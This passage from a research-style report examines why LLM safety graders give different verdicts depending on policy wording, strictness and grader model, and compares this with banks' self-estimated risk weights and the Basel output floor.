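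Low rates make this a practical problem. Suppose B tested its grader on 200 safe outputs and the grader wrongly flagged 2. The exact 95% interval for specificity runs from 96.4% to 99.9%. At the lower end, false alarms alone would exceed the 1.89% that B's grader flagged, so the corrected rate would be zero. At the upper end, the corrected rate would be about 2%, right at the pass mark.

Borsboom and colleagues show why it is risky for a company to measure its grader's errors once and reuse the figures for every system it tests, even when the grader treats identical outputs identically. Errors cluster near the decision line, so the grader's sensitivity depends on how many of a system's unsafe outputs fall near it. Suppose, using the figures from their example, that a grader misses 16% of unsafe outputs just over the line and 2% of those far over it. If 80% of a system's unsafe outputs are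 just over the line and the rest are far over it, the grader's sensitivity on that system is about 87%. If only 20% are just over the line, it is about 95%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger differences in a test of factual questions. The measure was Se + Sp − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On mathematics, one grader scored 0.64 on answers from the model Gemma 3 and 0.67 on answers from Qwen 2.5, so using one model's error rates for the other would have been reasonable. On biology, the same grader scored 0.18 and 0.53, respectively. Fiedler reports that sharing error rates between models in biology could produce a confident estimate that ranks the less accurate model higher. Grading facts differs from grading safety, but the same remedy applies, which is to measure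 the grader's errors separately for each system and include the uncertainty in those measurements in the final interval.

### Rankings, rates and passes

How much invariance a reader needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw, and a ranking requires the least. As long as a grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, the flagged rate rises with the true rate, so a grader with the same error rates on two systems will tend to rank them correctly even if those rates are unknown. Borsboom similarly notes that a bias affecting everyone in a group equally need not change their order. Deployer A can therefore use its own grader to learn whether this month's version of a chatbot is safer, by A's standard, than last month's.

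Research on search engines suggests that an overly generous grader can still rank systems fairly accurately when it grades all of them. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) compared several sets of automatic relevance labels with official human ones. One classifier graded too generously and raised every system's score, but its ranking was still fairly close to the official one, with a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.85 to 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. The most accurate automatic labels reached 0.93 to 0.94. When each supplier uses its own grader, however, differences between the graders can change the ranking. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that, in one test, the choice of grader moved a model's rate of appropriate responses by up to about 20 percentage points.

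A ranking can also depend on where the decision line falls. Suppose a rival chatbot produces 20 clearly harmful outputs per 1,000 but only 5 borderline ones. A's grader would flag 3.2% of the rival's outputs and 5.45% of the original's, making the rival look safer, but B's grader would flag 2.8% and 1.89% respectively, making the rival look less safe. The ranking is reliable only if one system has fewer outputs beyond every decision line a deployer might reasonably draw.

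To compare rates, the reader also needs to know each grader's errors on each system, and the graders' decision lines have to match closely. How closely depends on the size of the difference that matters. Borsboom notes that a bias much smaller than the effect of interest does little damage. If different lines moved the results by half a point and the systems differed by ten points, a buyer could ignore the mismatch. In the painkiller example, the lines alone create a gap of four points, which is twice the pass mark.

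Comparing passes is the most demanding comparison. Two passes show that both systems met the same bar only if the companies used the same decision line and pass mark, and any remaining bias is smaller than each system's distance from that mark. A reported pass doesn't include that distance. Borsboom holds tests that select individuals to a similarly high standard, because biases that cancel out across a group can still harm a person. In the dementia test, some questions favoured English speakers and others favoured Spanish speakers, and the total score was almost unbiased, but a patient could still be misdiagnosed. Similarly, an industry's graders could be right on average while particular systems passed only because their deployers' graders were lenient.

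Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a long dispute about it in cross-cultural research. Welzel, who created the index of values that the benchmark uses, rejects the strict requirement, and another researcher found that the index does not meet it across countries. Borsboom partly agrees that the requirement is too strict, because exact invariance means a difference of precisely zero, and a large enough sample will reveal some bias in almost any test. It makes more sense to ask whether the bias is big enough to change the decision. That standard is also more realistic for safety graders, but it still requires measuring how far apart their decision lines are, and two separate sets of local labels provide no way to do that.

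### What suppliers can disclose

Results can differ for several reasons besides the decision line, and a supplier can easily disclose some of them. The pass mark, for example, is a single number. If A had allowed 6% instead of 2%, its 5.45% would have passed, and any reader with both figures could see why.

The number of outputs is just as easy to state, and readers can use it to work out the sampling error. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses the binomial distribution for this. By that method, B's flagged rate of 1.89% has a 95% margin of about 0.8 points either way. If B tested the same system on a fresh set of 1,000 outputs, the system would have roughly a one-in-three chance of failing. But sampling error cannot explain the gap between A and B, because they graded the same outputs.

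The system version takes longer to describe because it covers more than the model and its safeguards. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also counts the interface, tools, access to documents, memory and deployment context among the conditions of measurement. The deployer knows these details and can list them, and should also say how many times the testers tried each prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one. They also tested an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, trying 160 ordinary prompts 50 times each with a setting that made the replies very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Earlier researchers, who tried each prompt once and used a different grader, reported 31%.

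Test items are harder to disclose in full, because developers can train on published prompts and prompts from real conversations may contain private information. A summary can mislead, because tests with the same name may have different contents. In *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (2020), the National Academy of Education makes this point about American schools, where pupils who take the "same test" may answer different questions under different conditions. Labels such as "harmful prompts" also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of them. A supplier that can't publish its items could still let an auditor read them.

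The decision line is the hardest to convey, because no single number describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to describe the people who wrote the grading rubric. It also asks them to report whether anyone checked an automated grader against humans, how many humans there were, their qualifications and how well the grader agreed with them. These requests are sensible, but A and B could each answer them by naming three qualified staff members and reporting agreement of about 99%. A reader would learn about the painkiller replies only by seeing some of them with each company's label.

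## Experiments on how far verdicts move when the grader changes

Deployers A and B reached opposite results on one chatbot because their graders correctly applied different standards. Researchers have run real graders on fixed sets of outputs while changing the safety policy, its wording or the model that applies it. Some of these experiments found that verdicts changed even when the policy's meaning stayed the same. In another, most of the verdicts that should have changed under a new policy did not.

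### Twelve wordings of one policy

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varied the grader's instructions while keeping the grader and the outputs fixed. Six language models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then graded every answer under twelve sets of instructions, giving about 28,800 verdicts. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. They called for either a claim-by-claim check or a single overall judgement, and either did or did not tell the grader that it was an expert. Zhang wrote three phrasings of each of these four combinations.

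DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and the average swing across the six systems was 13.4. Most of this variation came from phrasing, since the largest gap among versions of the same combination still averaged 10.8 points per system. One version opened with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and produced a rate of 20.3% for DeepSeek V3. Another opened with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric" and produced 37.5%. It is hard to tell from these openings which version is stricter. With a pass mark of 10%, Kimi K2.5, another of the six systems, would pass under six of the 12 wordings and fail under the rest.

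Rankings were more stable than rates. Kendall's tau between the rankings from pairs of wordings averaged 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 came last under all twelve wordings. Systems in the middle changed places. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 depended on the wording in 84% of the samples. *FUSE* (2026), a study of dangerous capabilities, found a similar pattern when it compared a grader with three experts in chemical and biological safety. The grader put items in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 on two sets of 50, but its scores were 18 to 24 points higher than theirs.

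Much of the movement in Zhang's experiment came from copyright requests. The share of responses graded harmful swung by 39.6 points for copyright and by no more than 5.4 for any other category. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 requests, so its swing alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The average rate across the six systems ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, so a test without copyright requests might have been much steadier. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The harassment rate did not change, but the grader found essentially no harmful harassment responses under any wording, so this result is weak evidence of how it would treat a borderline one.

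Zhang had no human labels for these responses and so cannot say which wording was right. The GLM-5 figure is also doubtful, because the paper reports a swing of 18.6 points in its main results and 6.4 in an appendix for what should be the same calculation. Zhang alone judged the versions equivalent. If "determine whether" asks for a stricter reading than "assess", some of the movement was a reasonable response to a different instruction.

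### Rewritten policies and looser ones

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), graders judged trajectories, which are records of what an AI agent was asked to do and what it did. The policy listed six kinds of violation, such as sharing a user's data beyond what the user had authorised. Three annotators checked each rewrite of the policy that was meant to be equivalent. A rewrite qualified only if all three agreed that it preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold.

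Graders sometimes change a verdict when they run again with identical instructions, so Weng and colleagues subtracted this noise:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that differ between identical runs

Equivalent rewrites changed 7 to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% also differed between identical runs. The 1.1-point excess was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

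The researchers also wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six violations. Under the strict one, sharing any user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient or that the disclosure causes significant harm. The researchers instructed graders to choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

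| Grader | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Differences between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed when the policy became lenient, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so the flagged rate fell by almost exactly the percentages in the second column. On the same 200 trajectories, a company using GPT-5.6-sol with the lenient policy would report an unsafe rate 59 points lower than a company using it with the strict policy. Of the experiments, this one most closely matches the case of deployers A and B, but the two policies are deliberately very different, and most real companies would probably differ by less.

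Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning had smaller effects, but some were large enough to change a close result. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts beyond its usual noise. Weng and colleagues give this as their maximum, but their detailed results show 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when they rearranged sentences. In one case, an agent republished copyrighted public-health material. DeepSeek rated this safe in three identical runs, but unsafe when "must not" in the policy was changed to "is prohibited from".

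The researchers tested whether such flips were confined to borderline cases. One of their benchmarks has two human labels for each trajectory, one made under strict rules and one under lenient rules, and they called a trajectory clear if the two labels agreed. In the rewriting tests, 18% to 43% of the flips after an equivalent rewrite were on clear trajectories. The range is 15% to 34% without the moved exceptions, which might reasonably draw a grader's attention to a different duty. These are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts. On clear trajectories, the excess flip rate was about 3 or 4% for three of the small graders and 6.5% for Gemini, so a buyer can treat this as an error of a few percentage points.

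GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of its model family and the only large grader in the study, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than between identical runs. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its flips fell on clear trajectories after equivalent rewrites, but run-to-run noise could explain those flips. One model under one policy is thin evidence, but it suggests that better graders may become less sensitive to wording while responding just as strongly to a looser policy. That would make each company's test more reliable but would not make results from different companies more comparable.

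A grader's stability also depends on the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four small graders to the most sensitive, with excess flips of 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.5%. A deployer that writes its own policy therefore has to measure its grader's stability again. Weng and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting the results.

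*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* reports that most of its graders kept about the same accuracy across three rewordings of their instructions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other two studies. If a new wording adds 10 false alarms and removes 10 misses, accuracy stays the same but the grader flags 20 more outputs.

### Redefining what counts as harm

The main experiment in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested whether graders apply a policy that departs from the usual one. Its largest in-house test set has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators recorded each prompt's topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy they wrote.

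The ordinary policy flagged only severe content on five topics, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation. The first of two altered versions treated everything about self-harm as safe and everything sexual as unsafe. The second treated any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. The altered policies required the 13 graders to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%.

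Graders were about as accurate without a policy as with the ordinary one, with a difference of about 0.02. The researchers conclude that the ordinary policy matches what the models had already learned about safety in training. So if a grader's policy is conventional, high agreement with human labels does not show that the grader is using the policy.

The idea of safety itself seems to make graders fall back on their training. A general inability to follow instructions does not explain the result, because most graders scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and other harmless subjects when the researchers declared ball sports unsafe and everything else safe. When the researchers rewrote the safety task without mentioning safety, asking graders to sort prompts into "category 1" and "category 2" by the same rules, graders made more than twice as many of the changes that the altered policies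 called for.

However, renaming the categories does not reliably fix the problem. Under the policy that swapped self-harm and sexual content, renaming raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the multilingual prompts from 57.5% to 68.1%. But under the policy that banned any mention, when graders judged prompts together with replies, it reduced balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing.

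Some graders consistently responded more to altered policies than others, with GPT-5.2 among the most responsive and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. The researchers found no significant correlation between this responsiveness and agreement with human labels, so a deployer that picks the grader with the best agreement score may get one that does not follow the deployer's policy. Products designed to accept a deployer's policy may not solve this problem, since *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that they handle such policies in substantially different ways. Image graders trained on fixed categories also struggle when a policy adds or redefines a category, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026).

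### Why one change worked and the other did not

Graders changed up to 71% of their verdicts in the study by Weng and colleagues but only 5% in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, most likely because the two studies asked graders for different things. Weng and colleagues kept the same six violations and changed how readily the grader should find one. The other study swapped self-harm and sexual content, which changed what counted as harmful. A grader can follow an instruction to be lenient without contradicting what it learned about harm, but it has to override that learning to call dangerous self-harm content safe.

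This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy that banned any mention of the five topics also set a stricter threshold, and graders resisted it too. How far apart the policies are probably matters as well. Weng and colleagues compared two extremes, each with an explicit instruction about doubtful cases, while the other team compared an ordinary policy with an altered one. In addition, graders judged agents' actions in one study and mainly users' requests in the other.

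The two studies also measured success differently. The 5% can be compared with a target, the 15% of verdicts that should have changed, but the 32 to 71% was reported without one. The human labels provide a rough target, since they differed between the strict and lenient rules on a quarter of the 200 trajectories. All four small graders changed more verdicts than that. Many of the changes were wrong, because the graders flipped 30 to 68% of the clear trajectories, which people had labelled the same way under both sets of rules. This comparison is approximate, because the policies that Weng and colleagues wrote may be further apart than the rules the labellers used. But it suggests that the graders responded to a general instruction to relax and did not reliably identify the cases to which it should apply. Neither team ran the other's policies on its own outputs, which would be the obvious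 test.

These studies point to two separate problems for someone reading an assurance claim. The deployer's standard can change the result, as it did for A and B, or the deployer can declare a standard that its grader does not apply. Suppose that A's policy says a suggested painkiller dose is unsafe without a reminder to check the packet, but its grader mostly follows its training and flags only 13 of the 40 borderline replies. If the grader also flags 9 of the 10 clearly harmful replies and raises 9 or 10 false alarms, the flagged rate is about 3.2%, although 5% of the replies break A's policy. A company with a 4% pass mark would announce that its chatbot had passed a test designed for people with liver disease, and would show an auditor a strict policy that its grader had not applied.

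Overall agreement with A's labels would still be about 96%, so the auditor needs a more specific check, using outputs on which the deployer's policy and an ordinary policy require different verdicts. If swapping the policies barely changes the grader's verdicts on these outputs, the grader is not applying the deployer's rule. This check suits graders that work from written policies, the only kind either study tested. A grader trained on thousands of local labels might apply the local standard more faithfully.

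### Changing the model that does the grading

Companies with identical policies may still choose different models to apply them. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same responses to grade and the same questions to answer. GPT-4o-mini had written the responses, 300 to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 to requests about violence, self-harm and crime. Each model answered six yes-or-no questions, including whether the response was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave enough warnings. The researchers then translated everything into five more languages and repeated the test.

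The graders agreed fairly well about violence and crime. On whether a response was safe, they gave matching answers about 90% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across the languages. On regulated advice they still matched 74 to 79% of the time, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01, no better than chance. (The published figures for French and Farsi are identical on all six questions about regulated advice, which looks like a copying error, but the other languages show the same pattern.)

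One answer dominates here, as it did for the grader that never flags anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't be giving it, while the other graders labelled most of it safe. Overlap can be high even when the labels don't distinguish worse responses from better ones. If five graders always answer "safe" and a sixth always answers "unsafe", 10 of the 15 pairs of graders always match, so overlap is 67%.

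A supplier of a financial chatbot could therefore get an excellent result from most of these graders and a terrible one from Haiku. The question "Is the response safe?" didn't specify whether financial advice is acceptable at all, so that judgment depended on the model. The AILuminate policy explicitly allows such advice with a disclaimer. A more detailed policy would probably reduce the disagreement if the graders followed it.

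Graders agreed more on questions about visible features of the text. Alpha was about 0.9 for whether a response refused a violent or criminal request, but close to zero for whether it was sensitive to the user's culture. Deployers could use this to decide what to automate, since people may need to judge the vaguer criteria.

Language also affected individual graders. On regulated advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts across the six languages 87% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46. In one case it passed an English response that lacked warnings but failed the Hindi translation for lacking them. In a separate test with reworded English responses, its verdicts matched 78% of the time. Some of that variation may be reasonable, because some rewordings were more enthusiastic and others more cautious, and endorsing a risky decision enthusiastically is arguably less safe. Vishnubhotla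 and colleagues had no human reference labels, so their results measure disagreement, not error. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* had such labels and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first among its graders in Korean but seventh in Japanese.

The two earlier experiments also show that results depend on the grader model. In the study by Weng and colleagues, pairs of the small graders given the same policy and trajectories agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts. When Zhang divided the twelve wordings among three grader models, average kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.47 and average tau from 0.89 to 0.74, although that design cannot fully separate the effects of model and wording.

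### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies tested graders that real deployers had tuned on their own labels. The most direct experiment would recruit many deployers, let each tune a grader as it normally does, and then run every grader on the same outputs. No published study appears to have done this, though other research covers parts of the process.

People give different safety labels to the same text. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators relabeled prompts from an existing safety dataset, and 27.5% of the prompts changed between safe and unsafe. These prompts were selected because a strong grader had misclassified them, so the rate for ordinary prompts should be lower. Language models used as annotators also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of them gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20%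 of samples from one dataset. Qualified people can also differ systematically. One of the three experts in *FUSE* was consistently stricter than the other two, so a company that hired only that expert would end up with a stricter grader.

There is also some evidence that different labels produce different models. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, describes earlier work in which researchers trained models on the same texts with labels from different groups of annotators. The models' performance differed significantly according to the annotators' first language, age and education. This is quite close to local tuning, but the groups were demographic, not the staff of companies with products to sell.

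The nearest commercial comparison comes from advertising, where brand-safety firms rate web pages so that advertisers can avoid appearing beside unsuitable content. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compared several firms' ratings of the same news articles. In three of the firms' disagreements about terrorism and crime, only Oracle rated the article unsafe. One firm, DV, also applied different rules to different categories. It marked articles as "severe content" whenever they had a high risk rating for alcohol or profanity, but did not mark seven articles that had a high rating for adult and sexual material. However, these firms sell their own standards and do not tune them to each customer's labels.

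The gap between real deployers could be smaller than these results suggest, because many of them start from the same built-in graders and template policies and may change little. It could also be larger, since a bank's compliance team and a game studio's writers might disagree about which topics matter as well as how strict to be. The experiment would need outputs from several kinds of system, because a grader that agrees with people on one kind of output may not agree with them on another, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns. Each deployer's staff would also need to label some of the shared outputs. Otherwise nobody could tell whether two graders disagreed because the companies had different standards or because one grader had failed to learn its company's standard.

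## Banks' risk models and state school tests: what happened when the tested party set the scale

No one has yet run many deployers' graders on the same outputs, but researchers have made similar comparisons among large banks and among American states. The banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and those estimates help determine how much capital regulators require of them. Each state decides what score makes a child "proficient" on its school tests. In both cases, outsiders found a way to measure how far apart the local scales were. For the banks, they also found good evidence that self-interest had shifted the estimates.

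### How a bank's own estimates enter its capital ratio

A bank's capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum for the capital ratio, which compares that money with the bank's risk-weighted assets:

capital ratio = capital / sum of (risk weight × loan amount)

Regulators used to set every risk weight. Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, sorted assets into broad groups with weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. Basel II, introduced in 2007, also let banks use an internal ratings-based approach, in which the weights depend on the bank's own estimates.

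Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, explain how banks' risk models work for loans to companies. The bank fits a statistical model to past defaults, using figures from firms' accounts and sometimes judgements about their management. The model estimates each borrower's probability of defaulting within the next year, which a loan officer can override. A fixed formula then converts that probability into a risk weight. In the advanced version of the approach, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default, how much the borrower would owe by then, and the loan's maturity.

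Suppose a bank has €5 million of capital, has lent €100 million to firms and must keep its capital above 8% of its risk-weighted loans. If every loan has a risk weight of 100%, the ratio is 5% and the bank fails. If the bank's own model produces an average weight of 50%, the ratio is 10% and the bank passes with the same loans and capital.

A German bank had to use a risk model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it, and then had to check it against actual defaults every year. A deployer that aligns a safety grader to 50 labels with a single command faces no comparable requirements. Even with these requirements, the bank models were hard to police, because many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

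### Thirty-two banks, one set of borrowers

One bank can report a lower average risk weight than another because its customers are safer or because its model assigns lower weights to the same risk. To separate these explanations, someone has to have different banks assess the same borrowers.

The Basel Committee, the body of bank supervisors that writes the international standards, compared 32 major international banks' own risk estimates for a benchmark portfolio of governments, banks and companies. *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. For some outliers, the difference was enough to move a capital ratio of 10% down to 8% or up to 12%, although most banks fell within a narrower range.

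The ranking was steadier than the levels, as in Zhang's experiment with reworded safety policies. Agreement on rankings does not help a bank supervisor much, because a minimum capital ratio applies to the level.

Banks' estimates were closest together for companies and furthest apart for governments. The Basel Committee suggests that a shortage of data may partly explain the differences, since borrowers like those in the benchmark portfolio rarely default. It also examined data on the actual assets of more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from broad differences in what the banks owned. Critics of internal models therefore can't attribute every gap between two banks to modelling tricks, but someone who sees only the two capital ratios can't tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference in risk.

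### Do banks short of capital report less risk?

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks on syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly to one borrower. The banks' estimates of default probability for the same loans differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the others'. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from honest errors in predicting rare events, so disagreement alone doesn't show bias.

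Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, looked for a motive behind banks' differing risk estimates. They compared banks within the same loan syndicates and found that those with less capital reported lower risk. The relationship remained when they controlled for each bank's fixed characteristics, in case some banks were always optimistic. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information about risk.

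These two studies are compatible, because a bank that understates its risk mainly when it is short of capital will not necessarily have consistently low estimates over a longer period.

An earlier version of Plosser and Santos's *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models* reports differences in default probability of as much as one percentage point across a portfolio. Differences that large could raise the Tier 1 ratio, which counts only the most loss-absorbing kinds of capital, by up to 33% for a typical loan portfolio. With an increase of 33%, a bank at 9% would report 12%, though most banks would gain less.

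### Germany's staggered switch

Germany introduced the internal ratings-based approach in stages, which let Behn and colleagues test what happens when a bank's risk estimates start to affect its own capital requirements. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use their own models, and these accounted for about half of the loans. They moved their portfolios to the new approach one at a time, typically over about five years, as supervisors approved each model. During that period they reported default probabilities for all of their company loans, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected their capital requirements.

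A firm might have borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks were predicting the same event, because loan contracts usually put a firm in default on all its loans once it defaults on one. Their estimates might differ a little by chance, but there was no good reason for the estimates to be lower in approved portfolios.

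For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default probability were 22 to 29% lower when they counted toward required capital than when they did not. Behn and colleagues calculate that this reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. If the same reduction applied to all of a bank's assets, a capital ratio of 10% would become 11.4 to 12.1%, which is close to the upper end of what the Basel Committee found.

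Default rates suggest that the banks' estimates were too low for the approved portfolios, rather than too high for the waiting ones. Borrowers in the approved portfolios defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, while the waiting portfolios did not show the same bias. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised required capital on the approved portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This figure is a rough estimate, but the pattern appeared in every year to the end of the sample in 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery.

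The banks also charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, so they seem to have priced in risk that their official estimates left out. The understatement was largest where it saved the most capital. It was larger for borrowers with low default probabilities, where the formula is steepest, and for banks that had little capital to spare or whose business was mainly lending. It was also larger under the advanced version of the approach, which leaves more of the estimation to the bank.

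Behn and colleagues say explicitly that their paper is not about fraud. When an existing loan moved into an approved portfolio, its estimated default probability did not change significantly, so banks do not appear to have gone back and lowered old estimates. The problem was in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual default rates than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009 and about one point larger in 2010.

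They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to influence it. One possible mechanism is that banks had less reason to record bad news that doesn't appear in a firm's accounts, such as a loan officer's doubts about the management. A model can become too generous in this way without anyone falsifying anything. A safety grader could become too lenient in a similar way if staff put more effort into correcting its false alarms than its misses.

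The yearly checks against actual defaults evidently did not remove the bias, partly because defaults were so rare. For 1,000 loans with the median default probability of 0.38%, an accurate model predicts about four defaults in a year, and a model that is 22% too low predicts about three. One year's results would not let a supervisor reliably tell the two models apart. The pattern became clear only in a central bank's register covering many banks and several years.

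Weak evidence suggests that an outside reference might help. The bias was smaller for firms that also had a credit rating from an external agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's. But only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, and the researchers mention the result in a footnote without giving figures.

### The case for internal models

Regulators allow internal models despite this record because fixed weights also cause problems. Under Basel I, a safe loan and a risky loan in the same group required the same capital, but the risky one earned more interest, so banks had a reason to choose the riskier borrower. Basel II's standard approach still gave unsecured loans to a German company without an external rating a fixed weight of 100%, whether the company's chance of default was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

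A good internal model fixes this by requiring more capital where there is more risk, and it may also encourage lending. Behn and colleagues found that banks using their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, particularly to firms that the models rated as safe. The models understated default rates most for those same firms. The researchers did not assess whether the extra lending was worth the loss of safety.

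The argument for local graders is similar, since a single grader for every deployer could ignore real differences between users, just as a fixed risk weight ignores differences between borrowers. The bank evidence doesn't refute this argument, but it shows that a method that is more sensitive in principle can be biased in practice, and that outsiders have difficulty distinguishing the bias from the added sensitivity.

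### A floor under the models

Regulators' main response was to keep internal models but limit how much they could reduce a bank's requirements. The reforms that the Basel Committee endorsed in 2017 include an output floor of 72.5%. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, with its own models and with the regulators' standard weights, and then uses

risk-weighted assets = max(internal figure, 0.725 × standard figure)

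The table shows three invented banks. Each has €5.8 billion of capital and €80 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method, so the floor is €58 billion for all of them.

| | Bank X | Bank Y | Bank Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets, own models | €40bn | €50bn | €70bn |
| Ratio without the floor | 14.5% | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk-weighted assets after the floor | €58bn | €58bn | €70bn |
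| Ratio with the floor | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.3% |

By the standard method alone, all three would have a ratio of 7.25%. The floor lets a bank's models raise that figure by at most 38%, since 1 / 0.725 is about 1.38. Within that limit, the banks' ratios still depend on their own models. The floor also treats X and Y alike, although X may have the safest loans of the three. It therefore limits the damage that a generous model can do, but makes the ratios less sensitive to risk.

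The European Union is phasing in the output floor, which will be fully in force by 2033. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reports that it will then raise risk charges by 8% on average. But the floor's final form is in dispute. A July factsheet from the European Commission (2026) says that banks will still be able to use internal models and promises a package of proposals in the first quarter of 2027. *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, says the proposals will cover the floor and its transitional treatment of loans to companies without a credit rating. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that making the transitional relief permanent would give banks the biggest reduction by 2033.

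Supervisors disagree about whether the floor is still needed in its present form. The French regulator wants permanent changes, while its Finnish and Dutch counterparts have resisted, according to Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*. Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reports the French case at the start of December, which was that supervisors' reviews and repairs of the models had already dealt with the unwanted variation. That may be true, and the German evidence, which ends in 2012, can't settle it. Using recent data to repeat the comparison of loans to the same firm would be a better test than either side's assurances.

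American regulators, by contrast, have abandoned the floor after fighting hard for it in the international agreement, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. They included it in a 2023 proposal, described in Simpson Thacher's *Basel III endgame evolution banking agencies propose major capital overhaul again* (2026), but left it out of the new version they published in March 2026.

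Although the American proposal has no floor, it would reduce the role of banks' own models in setting capital requirements for loans. Under the existing rules, the largest banks calculate their ratios using both their own models and the standardised method, and must satisfy the stricter result, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain in a June briefing written while the new rule was still a proposal. The proposal would replace the internal calculation for credit risk with standardised requirements, which leaves nothing for a floor to limit. Banks could still use models for some market risks, the risks of losses on traded assets, where the missing floor would make a difference. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the EU and UK apply the floor to those risks.

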